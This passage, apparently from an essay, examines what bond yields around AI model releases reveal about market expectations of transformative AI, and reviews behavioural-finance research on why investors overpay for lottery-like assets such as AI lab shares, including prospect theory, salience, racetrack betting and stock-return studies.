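Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before spending the money. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

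Chow and colleagues then put a published forecast of AI progress into a version of the model that allows for uncertainty. The annual chance of transformative AI started at 2% and rose to 4% after 2036. In 15% of cases it caused extinction, and in the rest it raised growth to 30% a year. The resulting 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformation by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points.

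They concluded that either investors thought transformation was unlikely for decades or the bond market was badly wrong. They estimated that, if the market was wrong, people who bet on rising rates could make at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought share prices were a much worse guide. In a companion post, they gave four reasons: shares would be worthless after extinction, governments might seize a winning lab's profits, the leading lab might not be listed, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of any profits. Anthropic's listing has since weakened the third reason. One commenter preferred chipmakers' shares as an indicator, pointing out that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year.

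Another commenter argued that M differs even between investors with the same income. Donors who want to influence how AI turns out would find money most useful in futures where AI arrives soon, so they could sensibly pay more for AI shares than someone saving for retirement.

### Would the bond market notice?

The most direct reply on the forum was that traders have no estimate of the probability of transformative AI. A price can only combine the thinking that traders have done, the commenter wrote, and almost none of them were trading on AI and interest rates. Others answered that traders who ignore an important probability miss profits, which gives somebody a reason to stop ignoring it. But according to another comment, that incentive can be weak inside a firm, and nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would make a bet on interest rates that might take years to pay off.

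Covid-19 became the test case. Some forum members recalled stocking up on supplies in early February 2020, but share prices did not start to crash until 20 February. Defenders of the market replied that 21 February was the first day several countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, which would mean investors were waiting for evidence that containment had failed. The episode suggests a delay of days or weeks, so it is little help in judging whether markets could overlook something for years.

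A bet on rising rates can also pay off too late to be useful. By the time AI transforms the economy, an investor who predicted it may be dead or too rich to care about the money. The bet is useful only if many other savers change their minds while money still matters. A few well-informed billionaires could not push rates up by spending more, because their extra consumption would be tiny compared with the world's savings. Low interest rates may therefore reflect the views of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

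Other objections are economic. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues themselves list cases in which growth would not change interest rates. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. It could also stay valuable if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's.

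Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates because people save as a precaution. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve, the rate given by the Ramsey rule falls by half of γ² times their variance. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the reduction is two percentage points.

The hardest question is who gets the gains. Chow and colleagues argue that investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would push interest rates up even if most people missed out. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) also finds that rates rise well before transformative AI arrives. In Maresca's model, a household's wealth when the AI is invented determines how much AI labor it controls.

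But *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) finds the opposite with a different model. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, because wealth shifts from people who buy safe bonds to people who hold risky assets. Demand for savings from Chen's displaced household also lowers the safe rate, by about two percentage points when the annual chance of a singularity without extinction is 1%.

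Theory alone therefore doesn't establish whether low interest rates are evidence against transformative AI. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing on a podcast why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. The podcast accompanies Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Bond yields around model releases

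Changes in yields avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare their timing with that of news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. If investors gave no thought to transformative AI, these releases should hardly affect the price of a twenty-year bond.

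Yet long-term yields fell around the releases. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Much of the movement began two or three weeks before a release, when outside testers sometimes already had the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad, using public forecasts on the website Metaculus of when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group, while the changes around the second were small and statistically insignificant.

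Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so the paper uses several tests to check whether chance could explain the pattern. One test replaced the release dates with random dates from the same calendar year, 5,000 times. Another kept the dates but shifted the whole series of yields forward and backward by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values, which are the probability of a change at least as extreme if the releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The p-values are adjusted for the number of different bonds tested.

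| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A third test ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. Larger forecast shifts toward early AI went with larger falls in yields over the shorter window, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Over the longer window, the relationship was not statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

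The sample is small and the windows often overlap. Silicon Valley Bank also collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, and a banking panic would itself lead investors to buy government bonds. Removing any single date barely changes the results. Removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the good-news result statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. The decline at long maturities also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. This is decent evidence that something about AI affects the bond market, but it comes from three years in which much else was happening.

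### Why good news might lower yields

Yields fell, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In the textbook model, a falling yield means that people expect to be poorer than they had thought, or that they now see a future in which money is worthless as less likely. Money could become worthless because of extinction, or because abundance is so complete that nobody needs to pay for anything.

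Andrews and Farboodi calculated how much beliefs would have to change. With risk aversion of 2, the average release would have to cut either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the perceived annual chance of a future without useful money by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, those cuts add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress lowered expected annual growth by almost 1.5 points.

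The price ratio between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity changed at maturities of nine years or more. If investors had changed their minds only about the chance that money becomes worthless, both prices would have changed by the same percentage, so they must have changed other beliefs as well.

Several competing explanations could account for yields falling while growth expectations rise. Maresca argues that buyers of safe bonds expect to lose out to owners of AI. Caballero, whose model Andrews and Farboodi describe, argues that an AI boom enriches people who save most of what they gain, and their savings push interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat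 against Kung, Lustig and Paron's explanation.

In Chen's model, an increase of only about 0.05 percentage points in the annual chance of a singularity would lower yields by 0.1 points and should raise AI stocks by around 5%. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic response in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, but Nvidia's share price varies so much that a 5% effect would be difficult to see in 30 events.

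None of these accounts explains why yields failed to rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the news was not really bad. The probability Metaculus forecasters gave to AI matching human intelligence before 2040 rose slightly, on average, even around the 13 disappointing releases.

The price of an AI lab depends partly on why yields fall. If they fall because ordinary investors fear being left behind, a dollar after transformation is worth more to those investors than the 12% example assumed, and a lab that pays off in that future deserves a higher price. If they fall because the rich are saving their gains, that dollar may be worth little to the buyers. Andrews and Farboodi cite Björkegren's finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Open models pass more of the gains to users and less to the labs' owners, so the difference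 is consistent with the fear of being left behind, though the two kinds of release differ in many other ways.

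## Why might investors overpay for a small chance of a huge gain?

A household that fears losing its income to AI has a sound reason to pay more than expected value for a share in an AI lab, since the share could pay off when the household most needs money. People also pay more than expected value for lottery tickets, even though jackpots are no more likely when they are poor. The best-known explanation comes from psychology. People choosing between gambles do not value a prize in proportion to its probability.

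### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out a theory of how people actually choose, as opposed to how they should. It departs from expected value in two ways. People judge payoffs as gains or losses from a starting point, and they multiply each one by a decision weight instead of its probability. The value of a payoff x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

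v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

Because the exponent is below 1, a second $100 adds a little less than the first. The 2.25 measures loss aversion: losing $10 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $10 pleases. The decision weight for a probability p is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, or five and a half times its probability. A 10% chance gets about 0.19 and a 50% chance about 0.42. The weight equals the probability at about 34%.

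These numbers are medians from only 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money on a computer for a flat fee of $25. The pattern looks more reliable than the small sample suggests. When the chance of winning was 10% or less, 78% of the students' choices favored the gamble over a sure payment of its expected value. When the chance was 50% or more, 88% favored the sure payment. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

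Even professional investors do not always weight outcomes by their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers about bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Most (68%) preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. This left the difference between the options unchanged, but 77% now chose the bet that could pay $75,000. A manager who weighted outcomes by their probabilities would have had no reason to switch.

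### What a 1% chance of $100 is worth

Suppose someone with these median parameters can buy a 1% chance of $100. The expected value is $1. At a price of $1.56, the buyer has a 1% chance of gaining $98.44 and a 99% chance of losing $1.56. The weight on the loss is w(0.99) with δ at 0.69, or 0.945, and the two sides balance:

0.055 × 98.44^0.88 ≈ 2.25 × 0.945 × 1.56^0.88 ≈ 3.1

So the buyer will pay up to about $1.56, which is 56% too much. The same person would refuse a fair coin flip to double a stake or lose it, and by the formula would want to win about $2.74 for every dollar at risk. The students asked for only about $2. The theory explains both buying lottery tickets and refusing fair coin flips, because people overweight the small chance of a jackpot and also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

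How much a buyer will pay for a long shot depends on whether they feel the price as a loss. Someone who already holds the ticket and is asked what guaranteed sum they would value equally is comparing two gains, so loss aversion doesn't apply. The table gives the figure for each case, calculated from the median parameters.

| Chance of $100 | Decision weight | Expected value | Highest price, felt as a loss | Equivalent sure gain |
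| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.055 | $1 | $1.56 | $3.72 |
| 5% | 0.13 | $5 | $4.60 | $10.00 |
| 10% | 0.19 | $10 | $7.30 | $14.80 |
| 50% | 0.42 | $50 | $26.70 | $37.40 |

A buyer who feels the price as a loss overpays until the chance of winning reaches just under 4%, while a buyer who compares gains overpays until it reaches about 24%. An investor using money already written off as a bet may be closer to the second case than one drawing on savings.

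The theory is called cumulative because it ranks a gamble's outcomes and applies the weighting from the extremes inward. The best and worst results therefore get extra weight, while an unlikely but middling outcome does not. In the hundred-ticket lottery at the start, the same buyer would pay about $2.14 for a ticket worth $1.59.

The formula's estimates are imprecise for very small chances. Tversky and Kahneman say it fits well for chances between 5% and 95%. The students they tested valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, while the formula gives about $7.40. They valued a 1% chance of $400 at only $12, while the formula gives about $14.90, so applying it to a 1% chance of a few trillion dollars is a guess.

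### From one buyer to a market price

A buyer with odd preferences does not necessarily move a price. In standard theory, investors diversify, so the risks specific to one small company cancel out and nobody pays extra for them. In *Stocks as Lotteries*, Barberis and Huang (2007; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008) asked what happens if every investor follows cumulative prospect theory and applies it to total wealth.

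If all returns follow a bell curve, prices match the standard model. Barberis and Huang then add one small asset that pays $10 with a probability of 9% and otherwise nothing, independently of the rest of the market. Its expected payoff is $0.90, so at a safe interest rate of 2%, a conventional investor would price it at $0.882.

At that price, every investor in the model wants a lot of the skewed asset, and demand exceeds supply. The price has to rise to $0.925, where investors are indifferent between two portfolios. One contains ordinary shares and none of the skewed asset, and the other holds $8.60 of the skewed asset for every $100 of ordinary shares. Some investors choose the first and some the second, although they all have the same tastes and the same correct beliefs about the odds.

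A small holding of the skewed asset is worse than either none or a large one, because it has a poor expected return and adds risk without giving its owner any real prospect of becoming rich. A large holding does offer that prospect. For example, someone with $100,000 in ordinary shares who puts $8,600 into the skewed asset has a 9% chance of turning that $8,600 into about $93,000. If they invested more, the bigger jackpot would add too little pleasure to justify the extra risk.

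At a price of $0.925, the asset's average return is −2.7% a year, 4.7 percentage points below the safe rate. Its holders pay about 5% too much even though they know the odds.

Small changes to the model's parameters can eliminate the overpricing. Barberis and Huang set δ at 0.65, between Tversky and Kahneman's two estimates, and loss aversion at 2.25. With a 9% chance of winning, the overpricing disappears if δ rises above 0.68 or loss aversion rises above 2.48. The overpricing is larger when the chance of winning is smaller.

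In Barberis and Huang's model, investors who want such an asset prefer to hold just one, even when they can choose from as many as ten independent ones, because spreading the money reduces the chance of a spectacular gain faster than it reduces risk. Survey evidence fits the general idea. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* measured the preferences of several thousand Americans and found that probability weighting helps explain who owns undiversified portfolios and lottery-type stocks.

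### Why short sellers may not correct the price

Anyone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Barberis and Huang allow this in a second version of the model, and the price of the skewed asset falls only from $0.925 to $0.924. A short seller of this asset usually earns a little but occasionally loses more than nine times the sale price. Investors who overweight small chances dislike shorting the asset because they overweight the chance of that large loss, just as they overweight the chance of a large gain when they buy it.

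A short seller could spread the risk over many overpriced assets. Ten assets were too few in Barberis and Huang's model, but they expect that 200 would reduce the overpricing considerably. There are far fewer than 200 frontier AI labs, and one technical advance could raise the value of several on the same day.

Real short sellers also pay borrowing fees, may have to return the shares at a bad moment and can run out of money before the price falls. These obstacles make it plausible that skewed assets stay overpriced, but Barberis and Huang did not solve a version of their model in which conventional investors trade alongside the others. They argue that conventional investors would face the same risks, but how much of the overpricing would remain is an open question.

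If investors overpay for long shots, companies and banks have a reason to create more of them, for instance by listing a subsidiary that works on a new technology. This new supply can partly correct the overpricing that short sellers leave in place, but it is limited by the number of businesses with a credible chance of an enormous payoff.

### The effect should fade as success becomes likely

Probability weighting inflates only small probabilities. In Barberis and Huang's example, the overpricing disappears once the chance of the jackpot exceeds 10.5%. That threshold is higher than the 4% for the single buyer above, partly because the expected gains on an investor's ordinary shares help offset the probable loss.

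The 5% chance of transformation that would justify Anthropic's price in the earlier worked example lies between those two thresholds, so overweighting may or may not be raising the price. The uncertain payoff makes this comparison even less precise. Overweighting is much more likely to raise the price of a pre-product lab with a 1% chance of success. If that chance later rose above one in three, investors who weight probabilities this way would start to underweight it and pay too little for the possible huge gain.

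The same formula describes how buyers respond to news. When a lab's chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, the decision weight rises from 0.055 to 0.081. This increase of 2.6 percentage points is larger than the one-point change in the chance itself, so the news has extra impact. But the weight rises by less than half while the expected value of the payoff doubles, because these buyers already gave the first 1% far too much weight.

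### A trillion-dollar company is not a small independent gamble

Barberis and Huang's skewed asset has to be worth less than 8.6% of the rest of the market, or there would not be enough buyers for it. Anthropic, which is worth $1.5 trillion, meets this condition. If all other shares in the world were worth $100 trillion, to use a round number, the limit would be $8.6 trillion.

But the number of enthusiasts matters too. If each of them puts $8.60 into Anthropic for every $100 of other shares, the enthusiasts need to own about 17% of those other shares to absorb the whole company. For a lab worth $32 billion, as Safe Superintelligence reportedly was in 2025, less than 0.4% is enough. It is easier to believe that one investor in 250 wants a lottery ticket in the portfolio than that one in six does. Enthusiasts owning only about 1.4% of other shares could have absorbed the stock that Anthropic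 and its shareholders sold in November, though the owners of the rest of Anthropic's stock must also have preferred holding to selling.

The bigger problem is that the model assumes the jackpot is independent of the investor's other holdings. A lab that built transformative AI would change the value of its suppliers, its rivals and many of its customers, so its jackpot would come with large movements in the rest of the portfolio, a case the model doesn't cover. *The Psychology of Tail Events* (Barberis, 2013) also notes that overweighting rare events can make shares cheap. The stock market as a whole has occasional crashes and no matching jackpots, so investors who overweight the crashes demand a higher return for owning it. A company behaves more like the market as it grows.

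Both objections are weaker if people judge each investment separately instead of by its effect on their total wealth. Even a small holding can then be exciting, and the price no longer depends on anyone making a large bet. Barberis and Huang thought a model that allowed for this might fit the data better, but left it for future work because it was hard to solve.

More recent work does treat shares one at a time. According to *Behavioral Finance at 40* (Barberis, 2025), this work predicts that investors accept a lower average return on a skewed stock but demand a higher one on a volatile stock, since loss aversion makes the swings painful. It also predicts that they demand a higher return when existing holders have large gains, because people with gains become cautious and want to sell. Shares in an AI lab are skewed, volatile and, for early backers, very profitable, so prospect theory does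 not clearly predict that they are overpriced.

### Is it a taste or a mistake?

The weight people give a probability when making a decision can differ from the probability they believe is correct. Tversky and Kahneman told their students the odds, so a student who overpaid for a 1% chance knew it was 1%. Nobody can tell an investor the odds for an AI lab, so the investor may misjudge them before weighting them. Barberis gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.001. Someone might judge it to be 0.002 and then give it an even larger weight when deciding.

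People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage favors rare, dramatic successes, so they are easy to recall and seem common. An investor who overestimates a startup's chance of becoming the next Google will pay too much, even if they weight outcomes in proportion to their estimated probabilities.

A taste for long shots and a mistaken belief about their odds can lead investors to pay the same high price, but better information should correct only the mistaken belief. Barberis cites one piece of indirect evidence for taste. Kumar, Page and Spalt found that the preference for skewed assets is stronger in Catholic regions of the United States than in Protestant ones, and Protestant churches have been less tolerant of gambling. Religion is more likely to affect whether people indulge a taste for gambling than how they estimate odds. The finding therefore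 suggests that taste plays a part, though the regions differ in many other ways.

It has since become less clear whether overpaying for long shots reflects taste or a mistake. Enke and Graeber proposed in 2023 that people who are unsure what a gamble is worth move their estimates toward a default answer. Suppose the default for a chance of $100 is $50, and a person gives it 5% of the weight. That person would value a 1% chance at $3.45 instead of $1, and a 90% chance at $88 instead of $90. In their experiments, people who reported more uncertainty about their own answers showed much stronger probability weighting. Barberis concludes that buying lottery-like assets is more of a mistake than researchers used to think. If so, the effect should be strong when investors value AI labs, since hardly anybody could be confident about what a small chance of trillions is worth.

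### Choosing to be optimistic

In *Optimal Beliefs, Asset Prices, and the Preference for Skewed Returns*, Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker (2007) model investors who enjoy looking forward to being rich. Optimism makes these investors happier today but leads them to invest badly. A small bias noticeably increases their pleasure, while the bad decisions it causes do almost no harm. The beliefs that make people happiest overall are therefore never quite accurate, except in a special case with two equally likely and equally priced outcomes.

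Each investor becomes too optimistic about one outcome and slightly too pessimistic about all the others. Optimism and investment reinforce each other, because someone who thinks an outcome is likely buys more of the assets that pay off if it happens, and someone who owns many of those assets gets more enjoyment from believing it will happen. When prices are fair, investors choose the least likely outcome, because a claim on it costs little and they can imagine a fortune while giving up the least elsewhere. Each investor ends up with a safe portfolio plus one long shot, and long shots can earn lower average returns as a result.

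That resembles how many people invest, but the basic model greatly overstates the effect. It implies that an investor who can bet at fair odds on an outcome with a 1% chance would come to believe its chance was about 84%, and would put most of their wealth on it. Brunnermeier and colleagues call their setup a "frictionless extreme" and note that other things may restrain people's beliefs. The mechanism still plausibly describes committed shareholders, whose confidence in a lab may grow because they own shares in it.

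### Payoffs that stand out

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Asset Prices*, attribute the overpayment to attention. In their account, investors compare what a share would pay in each possible outcome with what the market as a whole would pay, and they overweight the payoffs that differ most.

Suppose the market pays $1 whatever happens, while a share pays $5.50 with a probability of 10% and $0.50 otherwise, which also averages $1. Bordalo and colleagues suggest measuring how much a payoff stands out by dividing its distance from the market's payoff by the sum of the two payoffs. That gives 0.69 for the $5.50 and 0.33 for the $0.50, so the investor focuses on the gain. If the investor gives the $0.50 payoff only 70% of the weight it should have relative to the $5.50 payoff, they will pay about $1.18 for the share.

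If the chance rises to 30% and the prize falls to $2.17, the average payoff stays at $1. The gain remains the more striking payoff, and the price is still about $1.13. Tversky and Kahneman's formula would inflate a 30% chance by only 6%. If salience is the main cause, overpricing could persist well after a lab's success is no longer a long shot.

The theories also differ on how investors react to some kinds of news. Under both, investors overreact when a very small chance of a striking gain grows. But if the chance rises from 30% to 40%, the weight investors give the gain rises by about 11 percentage points in the salience example and by only about 5 under Tversky and Kahneman's formula. In salience theory, payoffs stand out only by comparison, so a given lab should look less exceptional when the rest of the market is doing well. Cosemans and Frehen, in *Salience theory and stock prices*,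 report that American stocks with striking upsides have earned low returns afterward.

### Rare events that people ignore

All of these theories assume that the buyer has the jackpot in mind. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev let participants sample each gamble's outcomes as often as they liked before choosing, rather than telling them the odds. These participants tended to give rare events too little weight.

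Bad luck explains part of why people underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience. Someone who samples a 1% event twenty times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Fox and Hadar attributed the whole gap between description and experience to such sampling error, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that some underweighting remains after allowing for sampling error. People may even overestimate a rare event's probability when asked for it and then underweight the event when they choose. Earlier experiments, which Szollosi and colleagues re-examined, seemed to show this pattern.

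Barberis sees two ways to reconcile these experiments with the signs of overweighting in markets, and finds some evidence for both. First, many of the choices that probability weighting seems to explain may be decisions from description, which can include simple reasoning about what might happen. A person who has never owned a battered stock can still work out that one has little left to lose and a lot to gain. Second, investors may overweight some rare events that they have lived through, such as stock market crashes. No investor has lived through transformative AI, but those given a vivid description of a huge payoff in a pitch or prospectus may overweight the chance of it. Investors who rely instead on how technology shares have performed during their careers have never seen such a payoff and may ignore it altogether, as some forum commenters suspected bond traders were doing.

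Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it. They might pay $1.56 for a 1% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $1, or they might pay nothing. A lab's share price could therefore jump from below the shares' expected value to above it when investors first take transformative AI seriously, even if the odds have not changed.

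## How well established is the overpricing of lottery-like assets?

Racetracks offer a cleaner test of these theories than stock exchanges, because a race ends within minutes and it is easy to count how often horses at given odds win. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) analyzes all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bettors who chose horses at random lost 23% of their money, partly because the track keeps a cut. Those who always backed the favorite lost 5.5%, while those who backed horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

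A dollar bet on an extreme outsider returned about 39 cents on average, and a dollar bet on the favorite returned about 94 cents. The same pattern appears in Australia and Britain, and in American data going back to the 1940s, although two earlier studies of about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan did not find it. The bias has lasted partly because it is hard to profit from correcting it, since even someone who knows about it and bets only on favorites loses money on average.

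### Misjudged odds or a love of risk

Bettors may overpay for long shots because they enjoy risk, or because they treat tiny chances as larger than they are. Simple bets on the winner can't show which explanation is right, since either one can reproduce the returns at every level of odds. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore studied the exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second.

Suppose horse A is at 4 to 1 and horse B at 9 to 1. A winning $1 bet on A returns $5 including the stake, so bettors are putting A's chance at 1 in 5 and, by the same reasoning, B's at 1 in 10. If A wins, B has to beat only the others, so its chance of coming second is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 1 in 8. Bettors who judge the exacta (A first, B second) in these two steps will put its chance at 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, which means odds of 39 to 1. For B first and A second, the same method gives 44 to 1. Snowberg and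 Wolfers found these average odds for such pairs.

Bettors who loved risk and knew the true chances would instead pay extra for the exacta because the whole bet is a long shot, so its odds would be shorter than 39 to 1. Across 197,551 exactas, predictions that assumed bettors misjudge the chances missed the actual price by 28% on average, and predictions that assumed they love risk missed by 34%. For bets on the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%.

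Misjudged probabilities explain the prices better than a love of risk does, but neither theory fits well at very long odds. The test also assumes that bettors judge an exacta, a bet on the first two finishers in order, in steps: first the chance that one horse wins, then the chance that the other comes second. If they misjudged the chance of the whole exacta at once, both theories would predict the same price. Snowberg and Wolfers add that the distorted probabilities could themselves reflect a taste for certain gambles, so the racetrack evidence doesn't settle whether overpaying is a mistake.

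### Shares with a recent jump

A lottery-like asset is a traded asset with positively skewed returns, usually low-priced, volatile and popular with individual investors. If such assets are overpriced, they should earn less later. Companies have no posted odds, so researchers test this by sorting shares by a feature that investors could have observed at the time and comparing what the shares earned afterward.

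In *Maxing Out*, Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw (2009) sorted American shares into ten groups each month from July 1962 to December 2005, based on each share's largest one-day gain in the previous month. They then measured each group's average return over the next month, weighted by company size.

| Group, from smallest to largest one-day gain | Average return in the next month |
| --- | --- |
| Groups 1 to 7 | 1.00% to 1.16% |
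| Group 8 | 0.86% |
| Group 9 | 0.52% |
| Group 10 | −0.02% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is 1.03 percentage points a month, or about 12 points a year. Adjusting for four factors known to be associated with returns (market movements, company size, price relative to book value, and momentum over the past year) increases the difference to 1.18 points a month. Shares in the top group had risen by an average of 24% on their best day.

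Buyers had reason to expect another jump, but on average they paid too much for the chance of one. A share in the top group had a 35% chance of being there again the next month, against 10% if the ranking were random, and its returns were more positively skewed than those of shares in the bottom group.

A share's past skewness is a poor guide to its future skewness, because one extreme month can dominate the record. Boyer, Mitton and Vorkink (2009), in *Expected Idiosyncratic Skewness*, so forecast each share's skewness from several characteristics. After adjusting for risk, the 20% of shares with the lowest forecast skewness returned 1.00% a month more than the 20% with the highest. This gap is close to the one found for one-day gains, and forecast skewness is a closer measure of what the theory is about.

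### New listings and over-the-counter shares

A newly listed company has no trading record, so Clifton Green and Byoung-Hyoun Hwang sorted nearly 8,000 American initial public offerings from 1975 to 2008 by the past skewness of returns in each company's industry. According to Goizueta Business School's *Initial Public Offerings as Lotteries* (2012), a summary from Green's employer, shares in the most skewed industries rose an average of 25.78% on their first day, compared with 11.44% in the least skewed. Over the following five years, the shares in the most skewed industries fell behind by 31% after adjusting for the returns of comparable investments.

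The money went from people who bought in the market on the first day to those who had received shares at the offer price. Green and Hwang found more small trades on the first day of a skewed listing, which suggests that individuals were buying from institutions. The first-day effect was also larger when investors were optimistic.

The most lottery-like shares trade over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on a major exchange. Bjørn Eraker and Mark Ready studied their returns from 2000 to 2008. In *Distribution of OTC Stock Returns*, LeCompte cites their 2010 draft, in which 83% of 11,260 companies had negative returns and the median share lost 97%. A few did extremely well. In Wisconsin School of Business' *Long Odds, High Price* (2014), Ready reports that the shares as a group trailed the market by more than 1% a month before trading costs and 2% after them.

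Eraker and Ready (2015) find in their published paper, *Do investors overpay for stocks with lottery-like payoffs?*, that Barberis and Huang's model, in which investors knowingly accept poor odds, is a plausible explanation. But they also find that companies that had once traded on a major exchange did much better than companies that never had. Ready infers that buyers misjudge the chances of unfamiliar companies, since a taste for skewness should have lowered returns on both groups. This inference holds only if the two groups were about equally skewed. Ready also mentions fraud, which loose disclosure rules make easier, and brokers that don't allow short sales of these shares.

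Disclosure itself seems to matter. *Outcomes of Investing in OTC Stocks*, a US Securities and Exchange Commission review of the academic research, concludes that illiquidity, alleged manipulation and poor returns all tend to be worse for companies with fewer disclosure requirements. Few OTC companies grow large or move to an exchange.

### Who buys them

*Who Gambles In The Stock Market?* (Kumar, 2009) examined 77,995 customers of an American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Kumar defined lottery-type stocks as those with a low price, large swings unrelated to the market, and positive skewness in those swings. Individuals favored these stocks, while institutions tended to avoid them. The investors most drawn to them were poorer, younger, less educated single men in cities, the same group that spends most on state lotteries. Holding these stocks cost the average customer an estimated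 1.10% a year after adjusting for risk, and more than 2.5% for customers with at least a third of their portfolio in them.

Kumar had to infer a taste for gambling from where people lived and what they earned, but Kormanyos, Hanspal and Hackethal (2022) could observe gambling directly. In *Do Gamblers Invest in Lottery Stocks?*, they used the accounts of a large German bank's customers to identify 12,783 who had paid online betting firms. By Kumar's definition, 12.1% of the gamblers with investments held lottery stocks, compared with 9.7% of investors overall and 17.6% of people who traded actively and did not gamble.

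Those active traders were wealthier than the average investor and earned more. Holding lottery stocks made no significant difference to investors' performance, though gambling was associated with lower returns. The picture of a poor gambler losing money on penny stocks may therefore not hold outside Kumar's sample, or may hold only for the 1990s. The German results challenge the studies of share prices less, because a share can be a bad investment on average even if a frequent trader who holds it for a week does fine.

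Attention and conversation also raise demand for lottery-like shares. *Attention, Social Interaction, and Investor Attraction to Lottery Stocks* (Bali, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) again compares shares that had made large one-day gains with shares that had not, among companies owned mostly by individuals. The table shows how much less the first group returned per month, adjusted for risk.

| What differs between the companies | High | Low |
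| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of analysts following the company | 1.33% | 0.75% |
| Size of the latest earnings surprise | 1.09% | 0.78% |
| How recently the jump happened | 1.47% | 0.61% |
| Population density near headquarters | 1.35% | 0.66% |
| Facebook friendships linking that county to others | 1.51% | 0.56% |

The first row is surprising because analysts usually help to correct prices. Here their coverage seems mostly to draw attention to the jump. The last two rows fit a theory in which people tell their friends about big wins but not about losses, so listeners become too optimistic.

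The same paper includes a good test of whether investors overpay for lottery-like shares because they like long shots or because they misjudge the odds. An investor who knows the odds and likes skewness anyway has no reason to be disappointed by a company's next results. But companies with lottery-like shares tended to report worse earnings than expected, and most of the shares' underperformance came in the three days around the announcement. Many buyers had evidently been too optimistic about profits. This doesn't rule out a taste for long shots as well.

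### When the effect appears

The price of lottery-like shares varies with the mood and circumstances of their buyers. Bonaparte, Korniotis and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Inflation Gamble* that inflation makes people feel poorer and more willing to gamble to recover what they have lost. Using American data from 1963 to 2022, they measured how strongly each share had responded, up or down, to unexpected inflation. In the most responsive fifth of shares, those with large one-day gains later earned 0.70 percentage points a month less than those with small ones. In the least responsive fifth, the difference was 0.15 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prices of the inflation-sensitive lottery-like shares took four to six months to correct.

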